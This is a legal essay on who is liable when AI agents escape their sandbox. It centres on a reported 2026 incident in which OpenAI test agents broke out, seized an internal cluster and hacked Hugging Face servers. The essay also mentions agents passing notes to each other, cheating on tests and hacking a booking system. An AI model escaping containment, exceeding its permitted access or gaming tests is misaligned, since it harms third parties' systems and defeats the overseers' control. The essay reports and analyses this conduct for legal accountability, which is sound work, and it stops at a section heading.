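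California argues the opposite in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's civil suit in November. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The state doesn't have to choose between "ignored" and "missed" in a civil case, but a criminal prosecutor would have to, because someone who ignores a sign has seen it and may be reckless, while someone who misses it is at most careless.

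The complaint also cites OpenAI's own statements, including almost a decade of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. These warnings help to prove that the company understood the general danger, but not that anyone thought a particular test was dangerous at the time. Knowing about a general danger doesn't by itself make a company reckless, just as a car manufacturer isn't reckless for selling cars merely because it knows that cars kill people.

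Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes how American prosecutors have seldom succeeded with this kind of case against a manufacturer. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The prosecution argued that executives had known about the defect and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme.

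In *People v. Knoller*, by contrast, a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of her building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. The state's Supreme Court later explained that the murder charge required her to have known that her conduct endangered somebody's life. Just Security concludes that an AI developer would probably have to ignore similarly specific and repeated warnings before a conviction became likely.

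OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than Knoller's 30 incidents, but much depends on when the company found out. If it discovered most of them by searching old records after July, they are weak evidence of what it knew in June. The incidents would also have to be warnings of the kind of danger charged. Knoller's dogs had already bitten people, while the known escapes have been warnings mainly about data and computer systems.

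Any developer that loses control of an agent from now on will find it harder to claim that it didn't foresee the risk. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models hacked outside organisations, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) includes an interview with Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon. He thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do, and that a repeat would be "at a minimum knowing".

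A company that carries out enough test runs can be practically certain that at least one will lead to an intrusion, even if it can't say which. Suppose it knows that one run in a hundred leads to an intrusion, and it carries out 500 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. For most companies, though, no reliable rate is public, and knowing that an intrusion will happen is different from knowing that somebody will be injured.

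Recklessness also depends on what staff believed about the sandbox. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a "misconfiguration" that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told there was no connection. Someone who honestly believes there is no connection isn't reckless about an escape through it, even if they checked poorly. After Anthropic's disclosure, other developers would need to explain why they hadn't checked.

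In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, advise companies to record their risk assessments, their containment measures and who approved the removal of any safeguard. They say this record can be an effective defence against an allegation of recklessness. But it can also be the prosecution's best evidence if the assessment describes the danger accurately and someone approved the test anyway.

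### Whose state of mind counts as the company's?

The dangerous conduct in an endangerment charge is a human decision to run or continue a test, so the charge doesn't require treating an AI agent as a criminal. The charge is harder to apply to a large company, which may divide that decision among many people who each know only part of what is going on. Corporate attribution is the set of rules that determine whose acts and states of mind count as the company's own.

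Under the broad American federal rule of respondeat superior, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1909, in a case about a railway that had paid illegal rebates. If such a rule applied, recklessness by the staff on call on 27 June could be enough to convict OpenAI.

But reckless endangerment is a state crime, and many states are more restrictive. For most ordinary crimes, the Model Penal Code holds a company liable only if its board or a "high managerial agent" took part in the offence, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. New York has a similar rule for most felonies but lets any employee's misdemeanour count against the company, which makes its basic endangerment offence easier to use against a company. Some federal courts have also combined what different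 employees knew to establish what the company knew. It is less clear that a company can be reckless when no single employee was, since recklessness involves deciding to take a risk as well as knowing the facts.

English courts traditionally attributed a crime to a company only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed it. In a large company, that usually meant a few people at the top. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of fraud or another economic crime if a senior manager committed it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to crimes in general, but only for conduct after it took effect.

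A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The head of a research division would probably qualify, while an engineer on night duty would not. The manager must personally have the required state of mind, so the prosecution can't combine one engineer's knowledge with another's decision. This makes it harder to convict a company whose senior managers are slow to hear about problems.

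*Employed Algorithms* (2023), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm caused as if a human employee had caused it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing. Johnson quotes him as saying that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the accounts of the incident would make them "read like a criminal indictment".

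A test of control could still apply to a developer that has lost control of its AI system, since employers who lose control of employees remain responsible for many acts they have forbidden. It would make sense to ask whether the company could decide how to train, deploy and supervise the system, and OpenAI could. It is less clear that OpenAI benefited, because agents that cheat on a test give their developer a misleading result. A court would also have to decide whether an agent can intend or know anything. In their written reasoning, the July agents described the attack as outside the scope of their task, which looks like knowledge, but no court has accepted such evidence as proof of an AI system's guilty mind.

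This proposal would make little difference to an endangerment charge over what happened in July, because nobody's life appears to have been at risk. It would matter much more to a hacking charge, because the agents did things that would be crimes if a person had done them.

### Computer-crime statutes

Hacking laws have the opposite problem from endangerment laws. The intrusion is easy to prove, but the statutes were written for people who meant to break in, as Sokhansanj notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026).

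The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the access while the agents were inside Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

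Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about a conviction, pointing to section 1030(a)(5)(B), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly cause damage. They think a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to give a hacking task to a very capable model with its safeguards off and a link, however restricted, to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The Act also defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, which copying a file does not necessarily cause.

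The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't close this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a self-copying program that spread across university, government and military computers and did more damage than he had expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, a manufacturer's software update allegedly damaged cars. Both defendants had deliberately sent software to other people's machines, even if they didn't want the damage, whereas OpenAI's staff had not sent the agents to Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues also cite a presidential order of June 2026 that gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI for illegal access, but it doesn't change what the statute requires.

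Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has similar limits. Under section 1, the person must intend to secure access and know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, looks more promising because it is partly an endangerment offence. It covers an unauthorised act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services or supplies such as water and energy. Recklessness about the damage is enough, and the maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the worst cases.

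An agent loose in a hospital's systems could easily create a risk of that kind. But the defendant must also have known at the time that the act was unauthorised. The Act treats causing something to be done as doing it, so starting a test might count as causing the agent's intrusion. Still, an engineer who expects the agent to stay in its sandbox doesn't know that an unauthorised act will follow.

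A developer's legal position may change once it learns of the danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, holding that someone who accidentally creates a danger and then becomes aware of it must take reasonable steps to deal with it. A developer that discovers its agents inside someone else's network and lets them carry on might breach the same duty. No court has applied *Miller* in this way, but the duty it recognised begins when a person discovers the danger, even if nobody has been injured.

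The British law firm Mishcon de Reya identified the remaining gap two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether, and when, it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. It also suggests that the next company in OpenAI's position may struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the consequences. Foreseeability would help to prove recklessness, but a hacking charge would still require intention or knowledge.

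Two American senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, have introduced a bill to fill the gap. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉, developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. OpenAI would find it hard to deny knowledge in a case like July's, since it was testing that ability. The dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable, and a company could be convicted for carelessness.

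### The argument that no new crime is needed

A bolder argument is that prosecutors needn't wait for an escape. It can already be a crime to fire a gun towards a place where others might be, or to build a bridge with substandard materials. On this argument, reckless endangerment already covers frontier developers if they are doing careless work on systems that could kill many people. A prosecutor could cite deaths that chatbots have allegedly encouraged, or compare the developer to the owner of a dangerous animal that isn't properly restrained.

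Even supporters of this argument concede that a conviction would be hard to get, and some people with more legal knowledge are pessimistic. One reason is that American courts are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people, and are more comfortable with conduct that closely resembles something that already has. If a reckless car chase is a crime, a reckless van chase surely is too, and probably a boat chase. Training an AI model is much less obviously comparable to building a bridge. Engineers know how much weight a beam can carry, so a jury can hear evidence that a builder ignored the limit. There is no comparable standard for how likely a model is to escape and kill someone.

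The argument may become stronger as developers agree on standards and the record of accidents grows. For now, deaths after conversations with a chatbot are weak evidence about escaping agents, because the people and the technical failures involved are different. The bridge comparison works best for a developer that knows about a specific hole in its sandbox, has evidence that an escape could reach something like a hospital, and runs the test anyway. That developer could possibly be prosecuted under existing law, but the case would be far narrower than one against frontier AI development as a whole.

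### Investigations since July

No prosecutor has publicly charged an AI developer over an escaped agent. As of 24 September, the FBI had announced no investigation of the hacks, according to ABC News. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

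State officials have been more active, mostly using civil powers. In August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Alabama then demanded documents under its consumer protection laws, according to *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (MLex, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California is asking for court orders and civil penalties in a suit it filed on 16 November.

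Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, said his company would not take legal action for the time being, but that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). Prosecutors don't need a victim's permission to bring a case, though the victim's help makes it easier to build one.

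The Florida Attorney General announced that prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The investigation does not concern escaped AI agents.

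## What does the rule in Rylands v Fletcher require?

A claim under *Rylands v Fletcher* depends on whether the defendant kept something exceptionally dangerous, whether it escaped, and whether it caused a foreseeable kind of damage. Unlike an endangerment charge, it does not depend on what somebody at the company knew.

English judges spent more than a century narrowing this rule. In the House of Lords case *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), the lawyers could not find any reported claim that had succeeded under the rule since the Second World War. The Privy Council is a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, including The Bahamas. In *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell* (2026), an appeal about a leaking petrol station, it took a more generous view of the rule.

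### The reservoir and the mine

In 1860 John Rylands hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. The site lay above five old coal-mine shafts, long since filled with soil and rubbish. According to the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the builders appear to have noticed the filled shafts but did not take the care they might have. Rylands took no part in the work and did not know of any weakness. When the reservoir began to fill, the water burst down through the shafts, ran through the old workings and flooded the mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby.

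Fletcher could not show that Rylands himself had been careless, and people were not ordinarily liable for the carelessness of their independent contractors. Fletcher lost in the first court but won on appeal in 1866. Blackburn J, giving the appeal court's judgment, said that a person who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk and must answer for all the damage that naturally follows if it gets out. Blackburn thought this fair because the neighbour had done nothing wrong and would have been safe if the thing had not been brought there. He compared the water to straying cattle, filth from a privy and fumes from an alkali works.

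The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed in 1868. Lord Cairns added that Rylands had put his land to a "non-natural use". He seems to have meant only that Rylands had collected water that would not otherwise have been there, but later judges used the phrase to restrict the rule much further.

In March 1864, while Fletcher's claim was before the courts, the Bradfield Reservoir near Sheffield burst and killed about 250 people. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges in *Transco*, accepted the historian Brian Simpson's view that public alarm over such disasters lay behind the decision in *Rylands*.

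### Bringing and keeping something dangerous

The rule covers only things that people bring onto land or collect there. A mine owner is not liable if water seeps by gravity into the mine below, but he may be liable if he pumps the water up and it then runs into his neighbour's workings.

The Privy Council held in *Rubis* that a person can be liable without owning or occupying the land, although judges often call the defendant the "occupier". Liability falls on whoever created the risk by bringing the dangerous thing onto the land and keeping it there. Rubis had let its petrol station in Nassau to another company, Fiorente, which owned the fuel and ran the business, and Rubis argued that this made Fiorente the keeper. But the lease required Fiorente to run the site as a petrol station and to buy fuel only from Rubis or its distributor. Rubis also provided the tanks and pipes, had the right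 to inspect and replace them, and controlled all major repairs. These facts were enough to make Rubis responsible. Fiorente might also have been liable, but nobody had sued it.

On this approach, a landowner who merely allows a dangerous use is not liable, and neither is a contractor who acts on someone else's instructions. The thing also does not have to be on the defendant's own land. The Privy Council quoted an English judge who saw no difference between letting a man-eating tiger escape from a field and letting it escape from a wagon parked on the road.

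Almost anything can do some harm if it escapes, so the courts have had to decide how dangerous the thing must be for the rule to apply. In *Transco*, a three-inch pipe supplying water to a block of council flats leaked unnoticed until an embankment collapsed, leaving a high-pressure gas main unsupported. The gas company sued the council for the cost of making the main safe, without alleging that the council had been careless about the pipe, and lost. Lord Bingham said that the defendant must have done something that he recognised, or ought to have recognised, as creating an exceptionally high risk of danger if there was an escape, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be". An ordinary water supply did not meet that standard.

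The test therefore depends on how much harm an escape would do, not how likely one is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemical store has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in any year, and that a leak would cause serious damage nine times out of ten. A water pipe has a 1 in 50 chance of leaking, but only one leak in a hundred would be serious. The yearly chance of serious damage is then 0.009% for the store and 0.02% for the pipe. The pipe is more than twice as likely to cause serious damage, yet only the store is likely to meet Lord Bingham's test. The test makes sense if it is meant to protect neighbours from disasters they can't reasonably be expected to bear, but it would be a poor way to reduce the total number of accidents.

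### Escape

During the war, the Ministry of Supply sent a Mrs Read to inspect the making of high-explosive shells at a factory run by J Lyons & Co. In August 1942 a shell exploded, killing one man and injuring Mrs Read and others. Lloyd's Law Reports' *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946) records that she did not allege negligence. She argued that people who make explosives should be strictly liable to anyone they hurt, whether inside or outside the factory.

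The House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing had escaped. According to the case summary *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd*, an escape means movement from a place the defendant occupies or controls to a place outside it. Under the rule, the company could have been strictly liable for a neighbour's roof broken by the same explosion, but not for injuries to an inspector standing beside the shell.

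Liability can also depend on exactly what escaped. In *Gore v Stannard* (2012), a fire among about 3,000 tyres at a tyre-fitting business spread to the premises next door. The Court of Appeal rejected the neighbour's claim partly because the fire had escaped rather than the tyres. In *Rubis*, Lord Leggatt, who gave the Privy Council's judgment, remarked that some might think this too subtle. The Court of Appeal's simpler reason was that nobody would reasonably have thought a stock of tyres exceptionally dangerous.

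### Damage of a foreseeable kind

For decades it was unclear whether a keeper was liable for damage nobody could have predicted. The House of Lords settled the point in *Cambridge Water Company v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993). A tannery at Sawston used a solvent to remove grease from animal skins. Until 1976 workers regularly spilled small amounts on the concrete floor, at least 3,200 litres in all. Everyone expected the spills to evaporate, but the solvent sank into the chalk and travelled with the groundwater to a borehole 1.3 miles away, which a water company had bought to supply the public. The Court of Appeal awarded the water company more than £1 million.

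The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Cambridge Water Company*. Lord Goff held that the defendant must have been able to foresee damage of the relevant type. At the time of the spills, a reasonable supervisor would have foreseen only that somebody might be overcome by fumes from a large spill. The escape itself need not be foreseeable, and taking every reasonable precaution against it is no defence.

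Solvent was still seeping from pools under the tannery, although by then everyone knew that it could spoil drinking water. Lord Goff decided that the tannery was not strictly liable for this later pollution. The solvent had passed beyond the tannery's control before anyone could have foreseen the damage, so the tannery's liability should be no greater than in negligence. A keeper who first learns of a danger after losing control is therefore in a much better position under the rule than one who knew of it from the start.

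### Defences

Blackburn J said that the defendant could avoid liability by showing that the claimant had caused the escape, and perhaps by showing that it was an act of God. An act of God is a natural event that no reasonable foresight or care could have guarded against, such as an extraordinary flood. Consent to the danger is also a defence, and it often defeats claims by tenants who share a building's plumbing with the defendant.

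The act of a stranger is the defence that has weakened the rule most. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), an unknown person blocked the waste pipe of a basin on the top floor of a building and left the tap running. The water ruined a dealer's stock of books two floors below. The Privy Council held that the man who leased the top floor was not liable, because a third party had maliciously caused the flood. A keeper who fails to guard against foreseeable interference by a stranger can still be liable in negligence, but the claimant then has to prove fault, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

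Lord Hoffmann thought this defence hard to justify. If people who keep dangerous things should bear the cost of escapes, it makes little sense to make the victim find a vandal and claim against him instead. He concluded that the rule was "not particularly strict", since it excluded the most common causes of escape. Lord Hobhouse disagreed about the principle, because he thought the defences concern what caused the damage. On his view, a keeper who relies on one is denying that his risk was the cause, not claiming to have been careful.

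Parliament can also remove liability under the rule by authorising the work. Unless the statute provides otherwise, a body that does what Parliament has authorised is liable only for negligence. The collapse of the Bradfield Reservoir helped to inspire the rule, but the reservoir was built under statutory powers, so the rule would not have covered neighbours whose land it flooded. Parliament has sometimes imposed strict liability instead. Since 1991 a water company has had to pay for most damage from a leaking main, "however caused", which includes leaks caused by vandals or storms.

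### When is a use "non-natural"?

*Rickards* also changed the meaning of Lord Cairns's phrase "non-natural use". Lord Moulton said that the defendant must be making "some special use" of the land that increased the danger to others, not just an ordinary use or one that was proper for the general benefit of the community. Almost any useful business could claim to benefit the community, and later judges mostly abandoned that part of the test. In *Cambridge Water*, Lord Goff did not accept that the tannery's use of chemicals was ordinary just because other tanneries did the same and the business provided local jobs. He called storing large quantities of chemicals on industrial premises "an almost classic case of non-natural use".

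The meaning of "ordinary" remained unclear. Lord Bingham said in *Transco* that the defendant's use of the land must be "extraordinary and unusual" for its time and place, as well as exceptionally dangerous. Lord Hoffmann treated a use as ordinary if it did not increase risk, and suggested asking whether the victim could reasonably have been expected to insure against the damage. The difference did not affect the result, because all five judges agreed that the pipe was not exceptionally dangerous.

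It did matter in *Rubis*, where a pipe at the Nassau petrol station began to leak in November 2012 and about 24,000 gallons of petrol escaped before the equipment was repaired in January. Lillian Russell, who owned a property across the road, sued. Rubis accepted that petrol is exceptionally dangerous if it escapes, but argued that storing it at a petrol station is an ordinary use of land because petrol stations are so common.

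The best reason for exempting common activities is that the risks even out. If nearly everybody on a street has running water, each household risks flooding its neighbours and being flooded by them. Making everyone strictly liable would mostly replace a risk of loss with an equal risk of having to pay. The Privy Council accepted this reasoning for household plumbing but not for petrol stations. Russell did not store thousands of gallons of petrol herself, so she was not imposing a similar risk on Rubis. Other companies were imposing that risk on other people, but this did not make it fairer to her.

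The Privy Council therefore held that an activity falls within the rule if it is specialised, "not carried on by a large proportion of persons", and exceptionally dangerous if it leads to an escape. The activity does not have to be unusual for the area. This fits Lord Goff's view of the tannery and prevents an industry from avoiding strict liability merely by growing. But it leaves some doubt over how to describe an activity. Keeping petrol is common if that includes the fuel in people's cars, even though very few people store it in underground tanks. The quantity and the way it is kept must matter, or the exception for common activities could cover almost anything.

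### Personal injury and the limits of *Rubis*

In the first half of the twentieth century, several people recovered compensation for personal injuries under the rule. In a 1938 case, a chair flew off a fairground ride and hit a woman who ran a neighbouring stall. But Lord Bingham and Lord Hoffmann said in *Transco* that such claims were no longer possible. They regarded the rule as a form of private nuisance, which protects people's use and enjoyment of their land and so does not cover personal injury.

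Lord Leggatt thought the rule might not be only about land, because the reason for making a keeper pay for a damaged house applies at least as strongly to a dead child. He gave the example of Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and a row of houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. If the *Transco* judges were right, those responsible for the waste would be strictly liable for the school building, but the families would have to prove negligence. He wrote that "[j]ustice is not achieved" by valuing "real property" above human life.

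This objection is strong, but it did not affect the outcome. Russell was claiming for her property, and the Privy Council expressly reserved its opinion on personal injury. It held that Rubis was responsible for the fuel and that storing it was a non-natural use. Those rulings bind the courts of The Bahamas. English courts may find them persuasive but do not normally have to follow Privy Council decisions. Two of the judges in *Gore v Stannard* said the claim also failed because a tyre business was an ordinary use of the land, and an English trial judge might feel obliged to follow them until a higher court chooses between the two views. The remarks in *Transco* about personal injury were not binding either, since the case was about a gas main, but they came from the highest court in the country.

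Richard Buckley, an emeritus professor of law at Reading, argues that *Rubis* could loosen the rule's ties to private nuisance and revive strict liability, according to the New Law Journal. Insurance Day's *Fuel leaks and strict liability* (2026) warns that businesses and their liability insurers may face more claims over dangerous substances. Both predictions depend on courts outside The Bahamas adopting the judgment.

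### Australia, India and the United States

In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), a contractor's welding started a fire in a port authority's building that destroyed another company's frozen vegetables. A majority of the High Court of Australia absorbed the rule into negligence. According to the House of Lords, the majority thought that judges could not apply the rule consistently, that its exceptions had already weakened it, and that most people who won under it would have won in negligence anyway. The Australian court still made the port authority pay. It held that someone who brings in a dangerous substance or activity must make sure that even an independent contractor takes reasonable care, and that the care required rises with the danger.

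The English judges declined to follow Australia, partly because Parliament had passed laws that assumed the rule existed. Lord Walker added that a claimant who could prove negligence might still need strict liability, since proving negligence against a powerful company can be slow and expensive. *Rubis* supports his point, because Russell alleged that Rubis had failed to maintain its equipment, but the trial judge made no finding on what the company had done wrong. The Australian approach would have required such a finding.

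India went in the opposite direction. On 4 December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people, oleum gas leaked from a factory in Delhi. In *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987), the Supreme Court of India held that a business engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous industry owes an absolute duty to the community. If an accident in that work hurts anyone, the business must pay, and none of the *Rylands* defences is available. Workers inside the factory and people outside it can both claim for personal injury. The court also said that a larger and richer business should pay more, so that the award would deter it.

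The court reasoned that a business that profits from a hazardous activity should treat accidents as one of its costs, and that it alone has the resources to discover the dangers and guard against them. The second reason is a good one for strict liability, but it doesn't explain why a careful company should pay when a saboteur caused the leak. The Supreme Court did not award compensation in *Mehta*. It left open whether it could order a private company to pay compensation in that type of proceeding, and told the victims to sue in the ordinary courts. Some judges later doubted whether the court's statement of the rule was binding, but in 1996 the court applied it to factories that had polluted a village's soil and water.

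American law dropped the escape requirement but kept a restriction on which activities count. The American Law Institute, which wrote the Model Penal Code, also publishes Restatements, which are summaries of judge-made law that courts may adopt. Its Second Restatement of Torts, in a volume published in 1977, makes a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for resulting harm to people, land or belongings, even if he took the utmost care. A court decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors:

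- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm;
- how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it is carried on;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

No single factor is decisive, which makes results hard to predict. A 2010 volume of the Third Restatement reduces the factors to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Under either version, Mrs Read would not have lost merely because she was inside the factory. The Second Restatement also holds the defendant liable when a third party's unexpected carelessness or a force of nature sets off the harm.

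The American test is narrower in one respect, because courts consider whether care could have prevented the escape. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a yard near Chicago, and the railroad sued the manufacturer for nearly $1 million in clean-up costs. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability, reasoning that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and that negligence law was therefore enough. The Privy Council said that this factor is irrelevant in English law, because a *Rylands* defendant is liable for creating the danger whether or not care could have contained it. A very dangerous substance that careful people can contain almost perfectly may therefore fall within the English rule but outside the American one. Many American courts have also held that petrol storage at service stations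 is too common for strict liability, an argument that Rubis made unsuccessfully.

American strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the blasters were not strictly liable, because blasting is abnormally dangerous due to the risk of flying debris and shock, not the risk of frightening animals.

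### An escape without damage

None of these changes removed the need for harm. *Rylands* has an event trigger in one sense, since a claim cannot begin until something escapes, but the keeper commits no wrong under the rule by letting it escape. Lord Leggatt approved the academic Roderick Bagshaw's description of it as a rule about "who pays when things go wrong". Keeping the dangerous thing is lawful, and courts do not use the rule to forbid it. If the thing escapes but causes no damage, the keeper owes nothing. The judges came closest to an exception in *Transco*, where Lord Hoffmann was willing to assume that the cost of preventing damage to the gas pipe would have been recoverable if the damage itself would have been.

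The requirement left Russell's own claim undecided. Nobody disputed that thousands of gallons of petrol had escaped, and the Privy Council held that Rubis must pay for any damage the petrol did to her property. But an earlier leak in 1994 had already contaminated her land, and no court had properly decided whether petrol from the second leak ever reached it. Maps of the pollution in 2013 showed it stopping short of her boundary, and the highest reading that Rubis's consultants took from the well on her property was less than one part in two hundred million. The Privy Council set aside an award of $159,450 and sent the case back for a trial on whether the second leak had reached her land. It advised both sides to settle because the costs must already far exceed anything she could win.

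## Would an escaped AI system fit this rule or its relatives?

When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, judges could treat the model as a dangerous thing under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, and its attack on the outside network as an escape, without moving far from the decided cases. The loss is much harder to bring under the rule, because the rule protects land and physical property, while the agents of July 2026 mainly took data and used up people's time. The rule is also of little use against a developer that publishes a model on purpose. Strict liability for dangerous animals and for abnormally dangerous activities avoids some of these difficulties but raises others.

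### Is a model a thing that somebody keeps on land?

Blackburn J's rule applied to "anything" likely to do mischief if it escapes. A model has to be stored on physical machines and does nothing until somebody supplies chips and electricity, so it is less unlike a reservoir than the description "a file of numbers" suggests. Judges have also not limited the rule to solids and liquids. Blackburn himself mentioned fumes, and in *Eastern and South African Telegraph v Cape Town Tramways* (1902) the Privy Council accepted that the rule could apply to electric current straying from a tramway.

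The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but pure software generally falls outside it, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A developer could argue from this that English law already treats software differently from physical goods. But the limit comes from the wording of a statute about goods, and *Rylands* has no such wording.

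Frontier developers often run their models in data centres that belong to cloud companies. After *Rubis*, the Bahamian petrol case, that should not matter much, because the keeper of a dangerous thing need not own or occupy the land. A cloud company that only rents out machines resembles a landowner who allows someone else's dangerous use of the land. If it also designed and controlled the network meant to isolate the agents, it would be more like Rubis, which provided the tanks and pipes.

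### Has anything escaped if the model stays in the data centre?

Nobody has reported that a copy of the models' weights left OpenAI's systems in July. The models kept running there and sent commands over the internet. Under *Read v Lyons*, something must leave the defendant's premises, so a claimant would have to identify what had left.

The easiest thing to identify as having escaped is the code that the agents ran on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI might cite *Gore v Stannard*, where the claim failed partly because only the fire had escaped, not the tyres, and argue that the dangerous thing here was the model, which stayed where it was. That argument seems too literal. A tiger that claws a passer-by through the bars hasn't left its cage, but few judges would excuse its keeper for that reason. In the tramway case, too, the equipment stayed in place and only the current travelled.

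A harder question is which boundary a thing must cross to count as having escaped. In *Brooks v Canadian Pacific Railway* (2007), a case about derailed train cars and ammonia, the plaintiffs pleaded that the cars were likely to do mischief if they left their tracks, even if they never reached anybody else's land, according to the legal research service Alexi. In another passage Alexi reproduces, plaintiffs argued that "escape" meant leaving the part of the defendant's land where the thing could safely be kept. The Canadian judge held that the thing must have "escaped from the control of the defendants".

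On that view, an agent that leaves its sandbox but stays inside the developer's network has not escaped. The rule would not cover the notes that agents left for one another in May, or their takeover of one of OpenAI's computing clusters in July. It could apply only once the agents had reached somebody else's system. The ability to drain a reservoir has never been a defence for an owner who hadn't noticed a leak. The same reasoning would count against OpenAI if it argued that it never lost control because it could have shut down the test at any time.

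### Is frontier AI dangerous and unusual enough?

Most AI agents would not be dangerous enough to meet Lord Bingham's test in *Transco*. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class, which is a far smaller harm than a burst reservoir would cause.

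OpenAI's July test, with the hacking filters off, is a much stronger candidate. One of the models was already publicly available with its filters on, so the danger depends on how the developer sets up the model as well as on the model itself. A court would therefore have to define the activity narrowly, for example as testing the hacking ability of frontier models without filters.

Described that way, the activity easily passes the *Rubis* test, because very few companies do it, even if many people use chatbots. Developers have a stronger argument under Lord Bingham's requirement that the use be extraordinary for its time and place, since every frontier developer runs such tests and a data centre is the obvious place for them. But Lord Goff rejected the tannery's similar argument in *Cambridge Water*.

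The foreseeability requirement also favours the claimant. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a post on a site run by barristers, compares the unknown flaw that let the agents out with the old mine workings that Rylands did not know about. OpenAI's ignorance of the flaw may be a good answer to a negligence claim, but under *Rylands* only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, and a break-in at another company is a foreseeable type of harm from a test of hacking ability.

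OpenAI could not easily call its own agents "strangers" to use that defence, because they were part of what it was keeping. The defence would matter more if a thief stole a model's weights or a user tricked a model into attacking someone. The developer could then blame that person, and the claimant would have to prove that the developer was careless.

### Stolen data and lost working time

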